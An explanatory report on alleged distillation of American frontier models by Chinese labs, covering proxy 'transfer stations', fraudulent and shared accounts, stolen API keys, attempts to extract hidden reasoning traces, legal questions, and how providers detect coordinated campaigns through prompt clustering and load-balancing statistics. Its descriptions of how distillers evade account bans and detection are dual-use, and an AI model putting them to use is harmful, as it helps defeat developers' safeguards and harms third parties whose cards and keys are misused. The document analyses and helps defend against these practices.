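# Unauthorised access to frontier AI models by foreign labs: evidence, attribution and reporting

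## How foreign AI labs reach American models that are closed to them

Unauthorised access to frontier AI models is the use of the most capable AI systems by people or organisations that the owners decline to serve. Since January 2025, American developers have accused Chinese competitors of using disguised accounts to query their models in bulk and training rival models on the answers. Most of the accusations have come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The US government joined them in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

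China's government rejects the charge. In July 2026 US officials alleged that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had built its Kimi K3 model on an American one. The Ministry of Commerce replied that Chinese companies had done no such thing, and also that the training technique at issue is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents.)

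### Accounts, exchanges and tokens

A closed model runs only on computers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company working with the developer. Outsiders never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, estimated in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of today's leading models probably take up several terabytes. Customers send requests to the model through a website or an app, or from their own programs through an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's answers over the internet. A request and its answer together are called an exchange, the unit used in most of the accusations.

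Models read and write text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and developers charge API customers by the token. A request for a short program might take 200 tokens and the answer 2,000. Each request must come from an account, which ties the traffic to a name, a phone number and a payment card. Programs identify their account by attaching an API key, a secret string of characters, to each request. Anyone who has the key can send requests that are charged to the account.

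Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, citing national security. On 4 September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it also barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company therefore cannot open an account under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data with the state, and it also cited the risk that its models' abilities would be copied. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, notes that OpenAI also warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from countries it does not support.

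Separate rules limit what customers may do with a model's output. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. A Shanghai lab that used Claude only to clean up its own code would break Anthropic's regional rule but not its training rule, while an American start-up that trained a rival chatbot on Claude's answers without permission would break only the training rule.

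### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a lab writes 10,000 coding tasks and sends each to a strong model. At 2,200 tokens per exchange, the exchanges total 22 million tokens. The lab runs the programs it gets back, discards those that fail, and stores the rest with their tasks. It then trains its own weaker model on these pairs. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower the sum of −log p(y | x) over all the pairs, where p(y | x) is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's answer y given the task x. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, and if the tasks are varied enough, some of the skill carries over to tasks that were not in the set.

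Chinese researchers have published work that uses the output of American models to train Chinese ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for an article that The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one of the papers, from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

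American labs also distil their own models, because a smaller model costs less to run and answers faster, and distillation lets it keep much of the larger one's ability. Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models. Toner notes that academics commonly distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts so long as nobody builds a competing product. A lab that distils its own model has an advantage over outsiders, because it can train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to each possible next token, while an outsider sees only the text the teacher produced. Accusers call distillation "illicit" or "adversarial" when it is covert, large in scale and done without the owner's permission.

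Saving computing power gives labs in China a further incentive to distil American models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that American export controls have left the country with a large and growing deficit of it. Distillation can save some by supplying good training data, but according to Toner's testimony it feeds only one part of a longer training process and cannot reproduce a whole model.

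A rival would most like to have the teacher model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer. If a program crashes on one input in a thousand, the final answer may be a single corrected line of code, while the trace includes the model's guesses, the test that ruled out each one and the point at which it found the fault. Training on a set of traces therefore gives a student model thousands of examples of how to search for a solution, which it would not get from the corrected lines alone. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, ranks traces as a prime target.

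Developers know this, and usually hide the trace or show customers a summary. OpenAI sends it to the customer's software only in encrypted form, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Several of the accusations concern attempts to make a model reproduce the hidden text. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives another reason to protect it. In the company's experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the harvested exchanges contained little on either subject, and Claude's safeguards against misuse did not carry over to the student.

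A strong model can also serve as a judge. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the student attempts each task many times, and training favours the kinds of attempt that score well. Human graders are slow, and a program can check only work with a definite right answer, so labs often have another model score the attempts against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. In the coding example, eight attempts at each of the 10,000 tasks would need 80,000 gradings. The teacher's scores shape the student throughout this stage, even if none of the teacher's own solutions enter the training set. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab behind the R1 model, had used Claude in this way. It has since accused Zhipu, a Chinese developer that trades abroad as Z.ai, of using Claude to score and filter training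 data.

### The routes

A lab that Anthropic will not serve can still reach Claude through a market that developed to serve other customers. A proxy network is a reseller that passes many people's requests to a model through its own accounts, so the model's developer sees only the reseller's accounts. In China it is usually called a *zhongzhuanzhan*, or "transfer station". *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the supply chain. Suppliers register or acquire accounts in bulk and arrange foreign payment. Station operators pool the accounts, replace those that Anthropic shuts down, and charge customers in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. The customers are individual programmers, companies, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so closing down one operator has little effect on the rest.

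Resellers in China barely hide their sale of access to American models. An occupant of one Beijing office building told The Information that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives found listings on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, with 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. They also reported that services built on freely available relay software have Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading Beijing universities among their customers. Qian also notes that Singapore, with fewer people than New York City, led the world in use of Claude per head in April 2026.

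Low prices drive much of the demand. Stations commonly charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian found offers at a tenth of the official rate. Qian's main objection to the American account of this market is that it treats a general grey economy as an instrument of a few labs, when most users are students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers who want a better tool. *Real Money, Fake Models* notes that official prices suit large companies, and that researchers in China, who send many papers to the leading AI conferences, have no authorised way to buy access.

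A lab that wants training data can hide its requests among those of ordinary customers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that one proxy network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts simultaneously and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Later that year, Anthropic linked two pools of accounts to Alibaba. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and electronics maker, so competing labs may be renting the same accounts.

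Some traffic arrives through legitimate intermediaries. Large cloud companies sell access to Claude on their own platforms, and aggregators, or routing services, give a programmer one account for models from many developers. Aggregators have honest uses and charge standard rates, but they put another company between the model's owner and the user. The US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation list both channels in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and add that aggregators automatically obscure details about the user. In a memo to Congress quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from.

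Anthropic alleges that proxy operators also open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from real companies, which then bear the harm. It is unclear how common this is. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* summarises an online discussion in which participants also claimed that operators use stolen payment details, but they gave no evidence of how often this happens.

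Access through shared subscriptions requires no theft. Anthropic sells monthly plans at a flat price as well as a per-token API, and a heavy user can get far more usage from a plan than the same money would buy through the API. Resellers divide one plan among dozens of customers. The three agencies say that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them across teams of developers, which cuts the cost of a large campaign (a set of accounts and requests that the accuser judges to serve one purpose).

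A lab can also buy ready-made exchanges. A proxy's operator can save every question and answer that passes through its computers. Qian thought these logs might be a more valuable product than the cheap access, though IBTimes UK noted that the research had not confirmed systematic collection and sale. In September 2026, Anthropic alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, had set up a proxy service behind a shell company to collect its users' exchanges. A lab that gets its training data in these ways may never have sent Claude a request itself.

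Anthropic also alleges that some labs send their own customers' questions to Claude. According to the September report, Moonshot AI silently forwarded requests meant for Kimi to Claude, returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It makes a similar allegation about DeepSeek. It says Xiaomi answered customers with its own model and later replayed the saved conversations to Claude.

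### Public accusations, January 2025 to December 2026

The accusers count in different units, so the figures below cannot be added together or compared directly. Anthropic counts exchanges, and its September totals cover periods ranging from 14 days to about three months. The agencies also refer to tokens. Google's figure, cited by Lawfare, is for queries. OpenAI counted requests that followed one pattern and the users who sent them. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds a broader count of users with similar prompts.

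The accusations also reached the public in different ways. OpenAI's first was a remark that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, as Liu (2026) recalls in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*; ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* dates the charge to January 2025. The case against Alibaba became public through a letter seen by Reuters, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, gives the date of the government's charge against Moonshot AI, and Ruberry (2026) gives the date of OpenAI's charge in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

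| Date | Accuser | Accused | Figure given | Form of publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | None reported | Public remark | ITPro, Liu |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek and other Chinese companies | None reported | Memo to the House Select Committee on China | Liu |
| February 2026 | Google | Unnamed | 100,000 queries | Company disclosure | Lawfare |
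| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges (150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million respectively) through about 24,000 accounts | Blog post | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Committee of the US House of Representatives | Chinese users and firms | 50,000 transactions on leading Taobao listings | Investigative report | ASIS |
| 23 April 2026 | White House | Foreign entities, mainly in China | "Tens of thousands" of proxy accounts | Memo | Axios, ASIS |
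| 25 June 2026 (press report) | Anthropic | Alibaba and its Qwen lab | Described as the largest known attack on the company | Letter seen by Reuters | Chen and Zhang |
| 22 July 2026 | US government | Moonshot AI | None reported | Public statement | OECD |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges | Joint advisory | NSA, CISA and FBI |
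| September 2026 | China's Ministry of Commerce | The United States, for distilling Chinese models | None reported | Reply to the advisory | ITPro |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Exchanges: Alibaba 151 million, Moonshot AI 23 million, DeepSeek 12.1 million, Zhipu 3.4 million, Xiaomi 400,000; no total for SenseTime or MiniMax | Threat report | Anthropic |
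| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | People associated with Moonshot AI | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in two days; over 15,000 users with similar prompts | Blog post | Ruberry, Tom's Hardware, Business Today |

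## The separate claims inside one accusation

Newspapers often report these cases as "lab X stole model Y." That sentence contains seven claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the next. In the table, M is the model that X allegedly trained on Y's answers. The last column assumes a reader who is 90% sure of each claim, given that the claims it depends on are true.

| Claim | Rests on | Chance that it and the claims it rests on are all true |
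|---|---|---|
| 1. The queries broke the provider's rules | none | 90% |
| 2. The queries formed one campaign | 1 | 81% |
| 3. People working for X ran the campaign | 1, 2 | 73% |
| 4. X's management directed the campaign or knew of it | 1, 2, 3 | 66% |
| 5. X used the answers to train M | 1, 2, 3 | 66% |
| 6. M owes much of its ability to those answers | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 59% |
| 7. X's government knew of the campaign or directed it | 1, 2, 3 | 66% |

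The 59% is the product of five 0.9s, one for each of claims 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Claims 4 and 7 branch off after claim 3, because managers or officials could know of a campaign even if nobody used its answers for training. Engineers could also train M on the answers without telling managers or officials.

Because each 90% takes the earlier claims as given, multiplying them does not treat the claims as independent. A reader who thinks the evidence for one claim also supports the next should use a higher figure for the next. To be 90% sure of all five claims together, the reader would need to be about 98% sure at each step. Strong evidence for the early claims cannot make up for weak evidence for a later one. If the reader is 99% sure at each of the first four steps and 50% sure at the last, the probability of the whole chain is 48%.

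The chain leaves out the possibility that a lab trained on answers somebody else collected and sold, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did with Claude's answers. In that case, M learned from Y even though X's people ran no campaign. So 59% is the chance that the whole chain is true, and the chance that M learned a good deal from Y by some means is higher.

### What would prove each claim

A provider can show a breach of its regional rule largely from its own records. It needs the terms in force at the time and evidence that the customer was in Shanghai or belonged to a company there. A breach of the rule against training rival models is harder to show because it depends on what the customer later did with the model's answers. Toner testified that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged the traffic a breach because its goal was to train competing models, so their finding on claim 1 already assumes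 part of claim 5.

Distillation does not always break rules. The NSA, CISA and FBI include GPT-oss-20b in their list of models that Moonshot AI used for distillation. OpenAI published its weights under an open-source licence, so anyone may download the model and run it without an account.

Claim 2, that the queries formed one campaign, needs evidence that somebody coordinated the accounts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reported identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. Similar prompts are weaker evidence on their own, because thousands of programmers may copy the same prompt from one popular tool. Accounts with a common origin may also serve unrelated customers, for example when a reseller opens 500 accounts on one day with one payment method.

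For claim 3, a provider has to identify the people behind the requests, for instance by matching request metadata to a named researcher. Neither a Chinese network address nor an account with a transfer station identifies them. Even a firm link to a company may not be enough, because an Alibaba programmer who rents access to Claude to debug code has no part in a distillation campaign.

Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, dated 10 June 2026 and addressed to two US senators, contains two versions of the claim. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab, according to Music Business Worldwide, a trade news site. Chen and Zhang give the same phrase. "Affiliated" could describe a Qwen researcher, a contractor, or an employee of some other business in a very large group. But Anthropic also wrote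 that "Alibaba executed the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". The phrase about affiliated operators amounts to claim 3 at most, while the later sentence names the company itself as the actor, and most readers will take it to include claim 4.

Proof of claim 4, that management directed the campaign or knew of it, would have to come from inside X, such as an instruction, an approved budget, a contract with a proxy operator or testimony from a participant. A provider has to infer management's role from seniority, scale and timing. Anthropic said in February that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that the timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted the company's public product roadmap, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. If these reports are accurate, a lone employee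 acting privately is an unlikely explanation, but the reports do not show who approved the work or whether top management did.

An American court recently required this step in a related kind of case. xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued OpenAI over trade secrets that a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly taken. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Claim 4 matters less in a suit over what employees did as part of their jobs, because American civil law generally holds employers responsible for such acts whether or not their managers knew.

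Claim 5, that X trained M on the answers, concerns events the provider cannot see, because its logs end when the answer leaves its computers. Any further evidence is in X's own files and, to a limited extent, in how M behaves. Accusers often point to the volume of queries instead, but a lab has other reasons to send a rival model millions of requests. It may be selling the answers to its own customers, as Anthropic alleges of Moonshot AI. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development. Labs also test their models against those of competitors. Each of these uses may break Anthropic's rules, and the answers may also end up in a training set, but volume alone does not show that they did.

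Release dates can be evidence against claim 5. The agencies named twelve American models and said DeepSeek took data from them between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek published later, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave.

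Claim 6, that M owes much of its ability to the answers, is the hardest to establish. The direct test would be to train M again without Y's answers and compare the two versions, which nobody outside X can do. The agencies instead argued that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' development work. But a lab can spend heavily on data that helps it only a little. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Toner told the Senate two months later that public information did not make clear how much distillation contributed, and that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese labs keep up.

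Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recommends escalating penalties against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, but acknowledges that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improves a model. The dispute over Kimi K3 has centred on this question.

Low costs are also weak evidence of distillation. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The omission makes the figure a poor guide to the total cost, but it doesn't show what share of V3's ability came from American models.

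For claim 7, about the government, the agencies used two wordings. In their summary they wrote that six named companies had extracted data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution they wrote that the country's AI sector had turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The first wording concerns campaigns by specific firms, while the second concerns an industry-wide trend, which officials could know about from press coverage. Both describe knowledge rather than an order. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also describes this as "awareness, not direction" and notes that it is hedged.

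CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes beyond the text by describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing, since a government can know of something without encouraging it.

"Likely" also has a numerical meaning for American intelligence analysts, whose published standard defines it as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies used the word in that sense, and a reader is 73% sure of claims 1 to 3, the chance that X's people ran a campaign and the government knew of it is between 40% and 58%.

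Proof of state involvement would be a directive, a report to a ministry or an intercepted conversation about the campaign. People often cite instead that Chinese law lets the state compel companies to share data and that, as Just Security recounts, the Chinese military has bought systems built on DeepSeek's models. Each may be a good reason to worry about where the models end up, but a state can buy a product without knowing how the seller made it.

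### "Unauthorised", "illicit" and "illegal"

The accusers call access unauthorised when the provider's terms exclude either the person sending the request or that person's intended use of the answer. The agencies use the word this way when they write that Chinese companies gain "unauthorized access, consequently violating U.S. AI companies' terms of use". Access can be unauthorised in this sense even if nobody has broken a statute.

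The main American computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), uses a narrower meaning. It prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the user's authorisation covers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not committed a crime under the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, despite his improper purpose. A provider's ban on a particular user matters more. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a company liable under the Act for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its network addresses.

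Suppose a programmer in Berlin has a genuine, paid account and collects Claude's answers to train a rival chatbot. The access is unauthorised under Anthropic's terms, but probably not under the CFAA. If Anthropic bans the programmer and they return under a false name, the access is very likely unauthorised under both.

"Illicit" has no fixed legal meaning here. In its February post, Anthropic used "illicitly" and specified breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, but cited no statute. Reports of the post used stronger language. Liu, writing for CNN, said Anthropic had accused the labs of "illegally extracting" Claude's abilities. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, wrote that they had allegedly "violated corporate law". Wording also shifted on the Chinese side. Chen and Zhang reported an expert's complaint that Anthropic was "using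 litigation" to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic had actually sent a letter to two senators.

### What American law covers

No American statute specifically addresses distillation. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a survey for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, concluded that the practice is "not obviously illegal" and that each existing doctrine covers only part of it.

Contract is the most direct tool. A customer who accepts terms that forbid training a competing model breaches the contract by training one. But a contract binds only its parties, and Tiwari points out that a lab may not be one if it sends its queries through an intermediary or buys the answers from a data broker. Breach by a direct customer can also be hard to prove. According to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, the provider must show who acted, through which account, with what intent and with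 what measurable harm. This means proving claims 1 and 3 above, and the provider may need something close to claim 6 to recover substantial damages.

Fraud charges do not depend on AI. Federal law punishes people who obtain property by false pretences over the internet, and people who use stolen payment cards or access codes. If a proxy operator opens 5,000 accounts with stolen cards, the cardholders are victims even if every customer only wanted homework help. The charge therefore fits the operator better than the lab. To charge a lab that only rented access, a prosecutor would have to show that the lab's staff took part in the deception or at least knew of it. Anthropic's phrase "fraudulent accounts" does not specify how serious the deception was; it could mean a stolen identity, or a real person's card with a false address.

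Liability under the CFAA depends on how the user gained access. Tiwari doubts that the Act reaches a distiller who has a valid key and a paid subscription and uses the system as designed. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that an ordinary breach of terms does not generally violate the Act, but considers that using false identities, misrepresenting credentials or otherwise getting around access limits could support a civil or criminal claim. Just Security considers unauthorised-access charges a more direct fit than trade-secret charges, but adds that American prosecutors could hardly enforce an indictment against people in China.

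A trade secret must be secret, which makes it hard to claim one in model answers that a provider sells to anyone who pays. The best precedent for the accusers is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker whose program copied 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website, then used them to build a competing service. Anyone could look up a single quote, but in 2020 the federal appeals court in Atlanta accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret. It reasoned that using a bot to collect more than a human could by hand might count as "improper means", and in 2024 it confirmed that the copying had been improper.

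Tiwari thinks the analogy to distillation is imperfect. Compulife had given the public only implied permission to look up quotes, whereas an API customer has express permission to send queries. The defendants in that case had also copied part of Compulife's copyrighted code. LawAI goes further and calls a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed on the facts the labs themselves describe. Toner allowed that a distiller who recreated a competitor's training data might be acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

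The January 2026 ruling in *Trinidad v. OpenAI* suggests a further obstacle. A user claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool, and Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of her outputs, but she had shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the court's view was that ownership does not amount to secrecy. A provider that gives its answers to millions of customers, and lets them own the text, would have similar difficulty calling those answers secret. Hidden reasoning traces have a better claim to secrecy, since developers take real steps to conceal them.

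Copyright is the accusers' weakest claim. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. A chatbot's unedited answers therefore have no copyright to infringe.

As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a Chinese lab over distillation. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when Lichtenberg covered its accusation in February, and the precedents Tiwari draws on involved insurance quotes, books and a machine-generated image. The closest case may be a trade-secret suit over jailbreaking (using prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules), which the parties settled before a court ruled on the merits, according to IIPLA's *Policy experts urge measured response to Chinese AI model distillation practices*.

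Members of Congress have introduced two bills, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026 and the BLADE Act in August. Both remained in committee in November. Both apply only to foreign actors, so neither would affect an American company that trained a model on a domestic rival's answers.

### The double-standard argument

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the agencies on 9 September 2026. Its spokesperson called the charges groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the spokesperson also described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American companies, and said that calling it an attack was a clear double standard. Western critics reached a similar conclusion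 by pointing to the American companies' own training data. The combined argument has three premises.

1. Distillation is a neutral and universal technique.
2. American AI companies have themselves trained models on other people's work without permission.
3. A company or government that condemns in others what it does or tolerates at home applies a double standard.

Neither side disputes the first premise in its general form. Anthropic calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", and the agencies accept it as a useful research technique. Both object to distilling someone else's closed model against the owner's terms and through false accounts. Whether a lab may distil a rival's model is a separate question from whether it may distil its own.

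The second premise has good support. LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training* reports that Musk testified in a California court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and that he said using other AIs for validation was standard practice. The ministry had also claimed in July that many American companies use Chinese models for distillation. That example is weaker, because the leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so a company that distils it has permission.

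Critics more often cite books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to authors who accused it of downloading their works from pirate libraries. Music publishers are also suing, and one claim covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic is contesting the music cases, arguing fair use. After the February accusation Musk wrote that Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Tangermann's *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* extended the criticism to Google, which complained of attempts to clone its Gemini model after it had itself trained for years on material from across the internet without paying for it.

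The settlement supports a narrower point than critics usually draw from it. Before the settlement in the authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. On that reasoning, Anthropic's wrong was in how it obtained the books, not in training on them. The accusers now make much the same argument about the Chinese labs.

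An article in Just Security replies that the February campaigns are not equivalent to scraping, because they deliberately evaded access limits through tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. It adds that copyright holders can sue American labs in American courts. The article also separates the government's case from the companies', since Washington's interest in keeping advanced AI out of Chinese military systems does not depend on whether Anthropic has behaved well.

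If, on this reply, the wrong is concealment and fraud, then distillation itself is not the wrong, and "distillation attack" is a poor name for the offence. The reply is also stronger for some forms of concealment than for others. A lab in China can reach Claude only by hiding, so a critic may answer that Anthropic's ban created the concealment. That answer does not excuse the use of stolen cards and keys, which harms people who had no part in the dispute. A breach of terms is not enough to distinguish the accused labs from their accusers because, as Just Security concedes, American labs often gathered their data in ways that may have violated websites' terms.

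The argument affects how much blame attaches to claim 1 and whether "stole" is a fair word. It does not affect whether the queries broke Anthropic's rules, or any of the other six claims, since an accuser can be hypocritical and still be right about who sent the requests. The ministry does contest the facts when it says "groundless", but Chen and Li's account does not make clear which ones. The ministry might mean that the accounts never existed, that the companies did not run them, or that nobody trained on the answers.

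Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, was more specific in June. He told Chen and Zhang that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data sources and better algorithms. If that is true of each accused company, claims 5 and 6 are false. Anthropic named SenseTime three months later.

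## How a company finds a coordinated campaign in its own traffic

A provider's log has one line for each request, with the account, the time, the text, the network address and the number of tokens. The log does not record whether one customer is behind 3,000 accounts, so analysts have to infer it. The claim that the queries formed one campaign (claim 2) depends on how sound that inference is.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. The company uses classifiers (programs that sort traffic into types), "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools that look for coordination across many accounts. Providers do not explain how these tools work, as Khilar notes in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). Outsiders can learn from the signs accusers have named and the detectors academics have built.

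### The signs that link accounts

In February Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it had seen many times. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights that are based on real data and come with complete reasoning. A reviewer could not justify a ban based on this prompt alone, because a consultant with a sales spreadsheet might send the same one. Programmers often start with a role description because it can improve the answer, and anyone who has to check the result has good reason to ask for full reasoning.

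According to Anthropic, variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. Suppose 300 accounts send 100 such requests each. An analyst who checks the accounts one at a time sees only moderately busy customers, but can find all 30,000 nearly identical requests together by pooling the traffic, removing the data that changes from request to request and sorting by the remaining words.

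These accounts are also used only for data analysis, whereas a company with 300 employees uses a chatbot for emails, contracts, code and travel plans. Anthropic treats such concentration as a hallmark of distillation, along with repetitive structure and content that matches what is most valuable for training. The last of these is weak evidence by itself, since the skills a rival would most like to copy, such as coding, are also skills that customers pay for.

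Timing can link accounts even if their prompts differ. Anthropic thought the synchronised traffic and shared payment methods in DeepSeek's case suggested "load balancing". Load-balancing software shares one list of jobs among many accounts, so that no account reaches its limit and the loss of one does not stop the work. Khilar explains why this produces a recognisable pattern. If eight copies of a program share forty accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request through another account, at most eight accounts are busy at any moment. The number of busy accounts hardly changes, because whenever one stops, another soon starts.

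Khilar measures this with a ratio, R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i and N is the total for the group. For unrelated customers, R is about 1 because the variances of independent quantities add. If each copy of the program is busy a fraction p of the time and picks at random among M accounts, R is (1 − p)/(1 − p/M). With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is about 0.2.

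Khilar found a group of this general kind by searching three one-hour extracts from the published logs of Chutes, a platform that runs AI models for the public. The group's 46 accounts had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in the same hour. If requests had reached the accounts at random, a standard measure of the spread in their request counts would have been about 45. It was 0.89, so a program was almost certainly assigning requests to them in turn. Khilar could not see who ran the accounts, and notes that sharing them may be legitimate on an open platform.

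Another group of signs is use that does not fit the type of account. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare usage with the account's subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for enterprise-scale throughput. CyberInsider's summary of the advisory also lists automated activity around the clock and single accounts used from several network addresses. Overnight activity on a personal subscription is less unusual than it was, because programmers can now leave AI agents running until morning.

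Regularity may separate distillers from heavy users better than volume does. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a simulation in which a distilling account makes about 130 requests a day and an honest heavy user about 125. The gap between requests varies by about 8 seconds for the distiller and 45 for the honest user, and the distiller's prompts vary less in wording. These figures were chosen for the simulation, not measured, so they show only which differences experts expect to find.

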